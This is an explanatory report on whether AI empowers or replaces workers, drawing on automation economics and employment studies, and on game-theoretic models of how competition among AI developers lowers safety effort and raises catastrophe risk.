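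- **Safety shares.** If audited safety effort at rival companies falls after a careful developer takes their customers, the objection gains strength.
- **Timing.** If rivals shorten their testing as much after a careful company's launch as after a careless one's, the entrant's good intentions do not soften the competition it creates.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of the argument for a careful leader. The argument gains support if OpenAI and Google use the time to extend their own testing, but if they use it to take customers, Anthropic will have shown its rivals that caution loses business. So far, there is clearer evidence of added competition than of any lasting rise in standards.

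### Care and kind of system

The claim about two sides also assumes that careful developers build tools for people while careless ones build replacements for people. The table sorts the two highest-graded and three lowest-graded companies in the Index by the kinds of system they offer, using the grades as a rough proxy for how careful each company is.

| | Assists a person | Does work from start to finish |
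|---|---|---|
| **More careful** | Anthropic (Claude as a chatbot), OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude Code), OpenAI (Codex, and a planned automated researcher) |
| **Less careful** | xAI (Grok as a chatbot), DeepSeek and Mistral (chatbots) | Agents that customers build on DeepSeek's and Mistral's downloadable models |

The two more careful companies each appear in both columns. A programmer can use Claude Code or Codex as an assistant, or hand over a task and come back when the agent has finished. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's planned AI researcher as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision, which is most of what a researcher does. OpenAI already reports that agents do 3.1 days of work for every day a person works.

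Mechanize, the start-up that wants to automate all work, is in the right-hand column because of how it describes itself, but its row is uncertain because the Index does not grade it.

The leaders of the careful companies openly discuss what their products could do to employment. Amodei has warned that AI could replace half of all entry-level jobs, and Altman once made a similar prediction. Agents that replace labour are a large part of what Anthropic sells, and they help pay for its safety research. Customers who choose Anthropic because it is careful are therefore also funding the automation of office work.

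## AI that empowers people and AI that replaces their labour

The same coding agent can assist a programmer or replace one, so whether an AI product empowers people or replaces their labour depends on more than its design. Economists who study automation start with the tasks people do at work.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a set of tasks, each of which goes to a person or a machine. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales, and a job is a bundle of such tasks. New technology can change the demand for labour in three main ways:

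1. Machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect).
2. Production gets cheaper, so output grows and employers need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect).
3. People get new tasks that they do better than machines, such as designing databases (the reinstatement effect).

The model follows the wage bill, which is everything that employers pay for labour:

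Wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is the worth of an industry's output minus the cost of what it buys from other industries. The labour share is the fraction of value added that goes to workers. Automation raises value added but lowers the labour share, so the total paid to workers can rise or fall.

Suppose an industry has value added of $4,000 an hour and pays half of it, $2,000, in wages. Automation then cuts the labour share to 40 per cent. If value added rises to $5,000, the wage bill stays at $2,000, but if value added rises only to $4,500, the wage bill falls to $1,800. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation threatens wages more when it saves little money than when it saves a lot. They call automation that displaces workers without saving much money "so-so technologies", and give automated customer service as an example.

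New tasks can restore the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement reduced labour demand in the United States by 0.48 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks added only 0.35 per cent. They inferred both effects indirectly, from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain.

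The model assumes that people have an advantage in the new tasks. This was true of database design in the 1980s, but AGI could learn new tasks as soon as they appeared, so the reinstatement effect might disappear.

### One tool and two occupations

The wage bill doesn't show what happens to each worker's pay. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If it takes the easy tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people qualify and they earn more. If it takes the hard tasks, more people qualify and they earn less.

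Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did many tasks that computers could do. Suppose that each occupation has 100 workers who earn $20 an hour, and that the same software takes over record-keeping and calculation in both. Suppose also, for simplicity, that total wages in each occupation stay at $2,000 an hour.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the software takes over | The easier part of the job | The harder part of the job |
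| Remaining tasks | Investigating discrepancies | Counting and stocking |
| Workers | Fall from 100 to 80 | Rise from 100 to 125 |
| Hourly wage | $2,000 ÷ 80 = $25 | $2,000 ÷ 125 = $16 |

Twenty of the accounting clerks could investigate an occasional discrepancy but could not do it well all day, so they leave. Almost anyone can count stock, so people who struggled with the calculations can now become inventory clerks.

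Something similar happened in the United States. In *Expertise* (2025), the longer paper behind their essay, Autor and Thompson report that accounting clerks' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17 between 1980 and 2018, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Across 303 occupations, pay generally rose where the required expertise rose. They acknowledge that productivity growing faster than demand for accounting could also explain the loss of accounting jobs.

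Both results are mixed for workers. The software made accounting clerks' expertise more valuable but excluded some people from that work, and it opened inventory work to many more people at lower pay.

### Five kinds of technology

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, Brookings, 2026) calls a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. It distinguishes five kinds of technology, only one of which clearly meets this definition.

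| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall, because more output can lower prices | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | May rise or fall, for the same reason | Unclear |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls | No |
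| Expertise-levelling | A fingertip sensor lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for established experts | Unclear |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need electricians to plan and maintain them | Rises | Yes |

Real products often combine several kinds. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first tells an untrained person which screw to turn, which makes a mechanic's training less valuable. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it also lets novices compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no established workers who could lose out. Only the third is purely pro-worker, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such tools may be rare.

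This test is stricter than what most people mean by AI that assists workers. A writing aid that helps someone produce the same reports faster might not pass. The test also leaves out part of what it means for AI to empower people, because a person can have a new and well-paid task while a machine makes all the important decisions.

### Three hard cases

A coding agent that works under one engineer's supervision probably makes that engineer more productive, but it also does work that other engineers would have done. Whether engineers as a group gain depends on how much more software customers order when it gets cheaper. Suppose 100 engineers finish 100 projects a month, and agents let each of them finish two. With the same agents, the industry needs 150 engineers if lower prices lead customers to order 300 projects a month, but only 75 if they order 150.

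The engineer also has to be in charge in practice, which means reading the AI's changes before approving them. Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague can review before accepting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that in popular open-source projects, 61 per cent of pull requests written by agents had no recorded review, though maintainers may have looked at some without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of accepted pull requests written jointly by people and AI had received no review or comment from anyone else.

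A system that reads medical scans can be used in at least three ways. A radiologist can use it as a second opinion, a nurse can use it in a remote clinic that has no radiologist, or a hospital can let it issue reports by itself. Radiologists also talk to patients and advise other doctors, so automating scan reading would not remove the whole job. The effect on their pay would depend on whether those other tasks need more or less expertise than reading scans.

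Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an AI assistant can be useful even if it makes mistakes, because an expert can catch them, while a system that works alone has to be almost flawless. They therefore expect AI to be better at collaborating with experts than at replacing them. But this argument gets weaker as AI improves, because the accuracy gains that make a system a better assistant also make it safer to use without an expert.

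Whether an AI tutor empowers people or replaces their labour depends on who uses it and how. One classroom tool would analyse pupils' answers to short quizzes and suggest how the teacher could group them and what each group should do next. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this pro-worker because the teacher decides what to do and learns to teach more flexibly, and a school might want more teachers to work with the groups. A school could also use similar software to run larger classes with fewer teachers. When a child whose family could never have afforded a private tutor uses such software at home, the child gains a great deal and nobody is replaced.

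Two existing products show how much AI's effect on workers depends on how employers use it. Empowerment Companion aims to make cleaners more independent by giving them instructions and checking their work by camera. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the underlying technology is much the same, and they don't know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion for surveillance.

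Design still matters in some cases. A Chinese delivery platform added a tool that converts between speech and text so that deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers could phone customers. These couriers had received worse customer reviews than their colleagues, but the tool closed that gap, and their overall performance then became better than their colleagues'. It's hard to see how an employer could use that feature to replace the couriers.

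### Why some people want to keep human labour necessary

Several writers think that people have power because others need their work, and that they could lose this power if AI did all the work, even if everyone received a generous income.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that machines built to imitate people tend to replace them, so workers lose bargaining power and become dependent on whoever controls the machines. He called this a trap because people who lose economic power also find it harder to change the rules. He also thought imitation was an unambitious goal. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of pottery and tunics, but no modern medicine. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing new things.

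Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues made a related objection in *How AI Fails Us* (2021). They argued that pursuing autonomous machines that outperform people gives too much power to a small group of engineers. They preferred a variety of systems that support human creativity and cooperation, which would include tools that help people coordinate.

Drago, who argued against Mechanize that people can steer technology, made the political side of the case with Rudolf Laine in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need of educated, productive taxpayers, so it has less reason to invest in its people or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to have the same weak incentives. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil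 and used much of the money for public benefit.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument beyond governments. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without human workers, soldiers, officials and artists. As AI takes over those roles, each could gradually stop serving those interests, and the changes could reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws. This could happen without any AI system trying to seize power, and even the people who own the AI might eventually lose control.

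In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposed drawing the line according to how a system is designed. He argued that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that developers should build powerful tools without that combination. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be extremely capable without being general or autonomous. This line is clearer than one based on how a system is used, but it mainly protects human control. A self-driving car is autonomous but capable only at driving, so it could fall on the acceptable side of the line while putting taxi drivers out of work.

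### The case for full automation

Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, want the full automation that these writers fear. They expect it to produce explosive economic growth, much higher living standards and products that nobody can yet imagine. When the company launched in 2025, Besiroglu said people would not depend on wages alone, because they also receive rents, dividends and government payments.

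If full automation made an economy ten times as large, a tenth of its output would equal everything it produces today. A fairly low tax could then give everyone, working or not, an income well above what they earn now.

The main disagreement is over whether anyone would pay that tax. Retired people already live on pensions and investments, but they can rely on a political system in which workers and taxpayers still have a lot of influence. Acemoglu and colleagues note that capital is distributed much more unequally than wages, so without redistribution most of the gains would go to a small group. Autor and Thompson also take seriously a future in which human expertise has no economic value. They think the hardest problems would be distributing income, organising society and keeping democracy stable when most people no longer have earning power.

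Supporters of automation have a stronger argument about the present, which is that many people can't afford a lawyer, a tutor or a specialist doctor, and keeping the human expert necessary keeps the service expensive. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that automation has made many difficult activities cheap and easy, including measuring blood sugar at home. They also expect self-driving taxis to be safer and more convenient for passengers, and perhaps cheaper, even though the taxis could put drivers out of work. The case for human-empowering AI is therefore a better argument against replacing people everywhere at once than for protecting any one job.

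### Why the market favours replacement

An employer can easily see how much it would save by replacing someone. If an employee costs $80,000 a year, software that does the whole job is worth up to $80,000 a year. A tool that makes the same employee 20 per cent more productive is worth about $16,000, and only if the employer has a use for the extra work. When Mechanize launched, it made the same calculation for the whole world and estimated its potential market at about $60 trillion a year in wages.

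Replacing people also takes less thought than redesigning their work. Simon Johnson, one of the three economists behind the pro-worker categories, told MIT Sloan that it is "the path of least resistance". Workers whose knowledge is essential can demand higher pay, so a company may also automate their tasks to weaken their bargaining position. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that this can profit shareholders even if it makes the company less productive overall.

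Developers respond to what these customers want, and many have built their businesses around automation software. They also have their own ambitions to automate work. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Benchmarks encourage the same goal because most of them measure what a model can do alone. METR's estimates, for instance, cover tasks that a model completes by itself. A developer could make its model much better at explaining its work to a colleague without improving the model's score.

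Even a developer without rivals would have customers who want to save on wages, but competition makes it harder to refuse them because another company can sell them the same agent. The customers face competition too, and one that keeps its staff may lose business to a rival that cuts costs by replacing workers. It is unclear how strongly investment favours automation. Acemoglu and colleagues say that nobody has authoritative figures on how much investment goes to it, and they base their own view on anecdotal evidence.

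### Human review as a bottleneck

Keeping a person in charge also slows a system down. If an agent writes a change to a program in 5 minutes and an engineer needs 30 minutes to review it, the agent could produce 12 changes an hour but the engineer can approve only two. The company can hire more reviewers, use the agent less or review less carefully.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that faced this choice. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers whose AI use had not changed to account for trends that affected everyone.

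Announcing the target made little immediate difference. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept growing with experience, and the company nearly doubled its output in the tenth month. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company had to undo or repair did not rise, so quality may not have suffered, at least in the short term. But people had become less involved in deciding what went into the code, and the company's productivity target did not measure this.

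These results come from one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and gave its developers unlimited access to the tools. He and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on what a typical company could expect. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the study cannot establish the exact size of AI's effect.

### What pulls the other way

MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a matching increase in downloads. One possible explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade someone to use it. If so, those tasks become more valuable as code becomes easier to produce. Another is that much of the extra code wasn't worth writing.

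Liability for AI's mistakes can also protect jobs. A hospital or bank that uses AI without supervision may have to pay for the harm the AI causes, so it has a reason to keep an expert involved. This reason is weaker where mistakes cost little or the customer pays for them.

Companies can also make more money from new products than from lower costs. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of Ford, which people remember for changing how they travelled rather than for saving a few per cent on production. Such products created work for mechanics and many others. A developer that helped its customers do something new might therefore earn more in the long run than one that only cut their payroll, but it would wait longer for the money.

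Workers can also resist. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but went on strike in 2023 partly because AI threatened to devalue their storytelling skills. Governments have influence as lawmakers and customers. Health care and education make up about 24 per cent of the US economy, and public policy affects what both sectors buy. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest directing AI investment towards tools for doctors and teachers, changing taxes that favour machines over workers, and giving workers rights over the expertise that developers use to train AI.

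### Young workers and exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on employment. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, then divides them into five groups.

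The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the group of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left their employment in the more exposed occupations about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers caused most of the shortfall by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing those they had.

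Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the way people use AI affects employment. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude according to whether the model does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Where people used Claude more for automation, young workers' employment grew more slowly. Where they used it more for help, employment among workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Claude was the product in both cases, so this is some of the best evidence that AI's effect on jobs depends on how people use it as well as how it is designed.

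The study does not prove that AI caused the change. Critics challenged the first version as soon as it appeared in August 2025, as Fortune reported. Occupations more and less exposed to AI were already growing at different rates before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Accounting for education also reduces the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers from about 18 percentage points to 9, and the smaller gap is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. National surveys show a similar but smaller pattern.

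Other results fit the AI explanation better. The gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when the researchers left out technology companies. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

One possible reason for the age gap is that AI is good at work that relies on knowledge people can write down and teach, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also have practical judgement, which AI may make more valuable, but people usually acquire it by starting in junior jobs. An employer that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately, while the resulting shortage of experienced workers appears years later and affects every company in the industry.

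## How competition lowers safety effort: the models

Economists and game theorists have built models of when a developer would cut safety work to get ahead. The decision usually depends on how much the developer gains by being first and how much of the danger it bears itself. The numbers in these models are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes.

### How a close rival makes the leader cut safety

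*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

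Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the stronger team is ahead by *d*. The stronger team's safety level follows in four steps:

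1. If the stronger team chooses safety *s*, the weaker team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*.
2. A weaker team that just overtakes will succeed with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, so that is what it expects to get.
3. A weaker team that stays behind expects *s*(1 − *e*), because the stronger team succeeds with probability *s*.
4. Overtaking is therefore better if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* being greater than *d*/*e*.

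The stronger team can stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than *d*/*e*, where *d* is its lead and *e* is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival's expected payoff would be almost 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.25 from staying behind. If enmity rises to 1, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The weaker team never overtakes in this game, but the stronger team lowers its safety to keep it from doing so.

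A team with a larger lead can be safer. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 or more lets the stronger team be completely safe. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a leader can use its lead to take precautions, but only if the lead is large. AI developers' leads are usually a few months.

### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's, including their own. A team might not know its own capability if it knew its budget and staff but not how hard AI is to build. The table shows the results of their formulas for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. That range is twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

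| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team knows them all | 42% | 23% | 67% |

If the two teams have an enmity of 1 and neither knows its own or the other's capability, cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by only half a point. It also adds a point of risk in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain is no larger than the loss, so both teams stay completely safe.

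When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams cut back on safety, and they seldom win. If teams also know each other's capabilities, even a very strong leader cuts back on safety when a rival is close behind.

Risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but more information doesn't always mean more risk. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent when each knows just its own capability and 42 per cent when each knows both. The result is about knowledge of capability, so it isn't a reason to keep safety practices secret. AI developers already know a good deal about each other's capability from public releases and benchmarks.

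Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity between teams through joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims. They also recommended merging teams, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak, careless one will win.

### Why firms may race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while those put into safety lower the risk of catastrophe but delay AGI.

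In one model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. A single firm has no rivals to beat, so it gains from speed only by getting the benefits of AGI sooner. A firm with rivals can also gain by beating them to the prize, and those rivals share the extra danger.

With enough firms, even the winner expects to lose on average from reaching AGI, but the firms still race. Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner, each firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent whoever wins.

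| Outcome | What a firm expects |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI | 0 |
| The firm builds it first | (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) = −12 |
| A rival builds it first | 0.2 × −100 = −20 |

In Dziuda's explanation, published by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects a rival to go ahead does better by trying to win, because dropping out wouldn't protect it from the catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A capability-focused company could therefore call for a slower pace out of self-interest, so the September 2026 calls to slow down are weak evidence that a company is safety-minded.

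*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of when firms invest. It describes a "suicide region" where competition makes firms deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose from doing so. A larger shared catastrophe does not necessarily restrain them, which challenges the idea that AI rivals will hold back for the same reason nuclear powers do.

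Legal liability could still help in that model, even though no court could collect damages after extinction. The same alignment failure could cause either a limited disaster or a total one, and a developer can't be sure which. A company that fears having to pay for a limited disaster therefore has a reason to avoid both.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the number of firms also affects whether giving each firm more resources is dangerous. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few enough firms for AGI to be worth having, they also reduce the risk, because firms spend some of them on safety. With more firms than that, extra resources increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI riskier in a market with few developers. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, and that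 a cautious public project could encourage private firms to be more careful.

### When two rivals are worse than five

A year earlier, one of the same economists had found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) that extra competitors could make development safer. In the model, each firm chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but a catastrophe happens if any product passes an unknown danger level, so only the least restricted product affects the risk.

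A firm that is more careful than its least careful rival gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its restrictions to match that rival's. All the firms end up at the same level. How much restraint they can sustain depends only on the firm that most wants to win, because it is the first to abandon a stricter standard.

Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, because one firm's care achieves nothing if the others take none. There may also be a safer equilibrium, in which case the firms face a problem much like the assurance game and could benefit from agreeing on a standard. But if a small advantage in strength is decisive enough, the firms abandon all restrictions even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

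Polborn's condition for a safe equilibrium includes a measure of the pressure to loosen restrictions:

Pressure = *a*(*N* − 1)*v* / [*N*(*N* + *v*)]

Here *N* is the number of firms, *a* is how much the stronger product is favoured, and *v* is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If *a* is 1 and *v* is 0.1, the pressure is about 0.024 with two firms and 0.016 with five, a fall of about a third. The pressure falls because a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins when there are more rivals.

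This result holds only if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. If *v* is above 1, three firms face more pressure than two. The model also has no fixed pool of resources for firms to divide. Its result and the later one can therefore both be correct, but for different industries. A merger between AI developers would not automatically make them safer.

### How racing shortens the time for safety research

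In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that faster development leaves less time for safety research. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

In one model, three identical laboratories each devote 5 per cent of their compute to safety research. They divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Both using a capable AI system and training a stronger one are dangerous. Safety knowledge accumulates each month and reduces both dangers. Slowing down gives that knowledge time to grow, but it also means the laboratories spend longer with each dangerous system.

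Cutting research compute slows progress less than one might expect. Total compute doubles every six months in the model, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. A laboratory that puts half its compute into research finishes in 18 months. With a different share, *x*, it finishes in *T* months, where:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1)

If the laboratory halves its research share to 25 per cent, the calculation is:

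1. 2^1.5 is about 2.83, so the last bracket is 1.83.
2. √(0.5/0.25) is about 1.41, and 1.41 × 1.83 is about 2.59.
3. Adding 1 gives 3.59, which is 2 to the power of 1.84.
4. *T* is therefore 12 × 1.84, or 22.1 months.

Halving research compute lengthens the takeoff period by only about four months. To extend the period to 69 months, the laboratory would have to cut research to 0.06 per cent of its compute, which would nearly stop the research.

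### The prize and the shared danger

A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over time. A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year adds up to 12 per cent, or about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. For a racing laboratory, the hurdle has three parts:

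Hurdle = *r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*w*

- **Impatience.** Money is worth more sooner, so each month of delay costs the laboratory *r*, which is 0.25 per cent.
- **The hazard externality.** With three laboratories, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. This adds another 0.50 per cent.
- **The contest.** The first to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize. Here *k* measures how much a head start helps, and *w* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets *k* at 0.075 and *w* at one-half, so this part is 7.5 per cent.

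The total is about 8.3 per cent. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, instead of one in three.

A common rule would set the same research share for every laboratory. The industry as a whole bears all the danger and gets the prize whoever wins, so impatience is the only remaining reason not to delay, and the safety gain needed to justify a month's delay falls to 0.25 per cent. A racing laboratory therefore requires a safety gain 33 times as large as the industry would if it decided together.

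| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Because the common rule maximises only the laboratories' joint profit, it also ignores what customers lose by waiting for better AI.

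The share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which of two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement from a common rule. Making each laboratory count all the danger from its own research first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards provides the remaining 39 per cent of the improvement. The contest's share averages about 65 per cent across the two orders.

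The order matters because the two forces multiply. When a laboratory bears only a third of the danger it creates, every private reason for speed, including the prize, counts three times as much.

### How much depends on the assumed numbers

The 18 months and the 75 per cent in the top row of the table are inputs. Gan took them and the number of laboratories from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI. That example relies on judgement. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories devote half their compute to research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. The contest therefore accounts for a large part of the hurdle mainly because of these choices.

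If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. The contest then accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if Gan removes it before the hazard externality, 20 per cent if Gan removes it after, and 44 per cent on average. Racing is still more dangerous than a common rule, but on average the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

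If the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8 per cent, no strength of contest makes laboratories choose the assumed 50 per cent research share, because impatience and the hazard externality alone push them above it. Surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, which are below this limit, but Gan argues that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than those general estimates. The calibration also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months.

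The number of rivals also has a large effect. With two laboratories, the racing research share is 11 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four or five, research takes all the compute not reserved for safety, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 per cent. This comparison differs from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model because it gives each laboratory its own compute instead of dividing a fixed amount.

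### One laboratory's restraint, open publication and audits

If one laboratory alone adopts the common-rule share, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is only about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that binds all three. The careful laboratory also has a strong reason to speed up again, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge would not last.

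Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one company credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is large enough. With three companies, it has to be more than three times what each would be worth without it, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, one company's caution makes the others speed up.

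Immediate open publication would work much better in the model. If every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also speed up all the others and add to the danger they share. Each laboratory would bear the full consequences of its own research, so it would choose the same pace as under a common rule.

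Perfect copying removes the reason to race, but delayed copying leaves the leader some advantage. Gan leaves out that real laboratories keep some research private and that anything they publish reaches foreign competitors.

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It doesn't limit the speed of research, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged, although audits could still reduce the risk by increasing safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. The laboratories would undo some of the benefit by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, taking compute from customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 per cent.

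These figures probably understate the cost of extra safety to a real developer. The model leaves out revenue from customers, so a developer in the model loses nothing by taking compute away from them. A real developer might cut safety to protect that revenue, or refuse to take compute from customers to speed up research.

### Waiting for a rival to take the first risk

Competition can also make a firm more cautious than is best for its industry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or test it and decide later. An early release reveals whether the system is unsafe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market, but the other firm learns from what happens.

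How much it learns depends on how similar the two systems are. Two extreme cases show how this can push firms in opposite directions:

- **Perfect tests.** Firms can learn everything without a release, so together they would earn more by waiting. Each may still release early to win customers, which causes a race to the bottom.
- **Identical risks and poor tests.** A rival's release reveals everything that a firm needs to know about its own system. Each firm would like the other to go first, so fewer release early than would maximise their joint profit.

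The race to the bottom can also intensify when firms' systems are more similar. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to face a successful rival with a head start.

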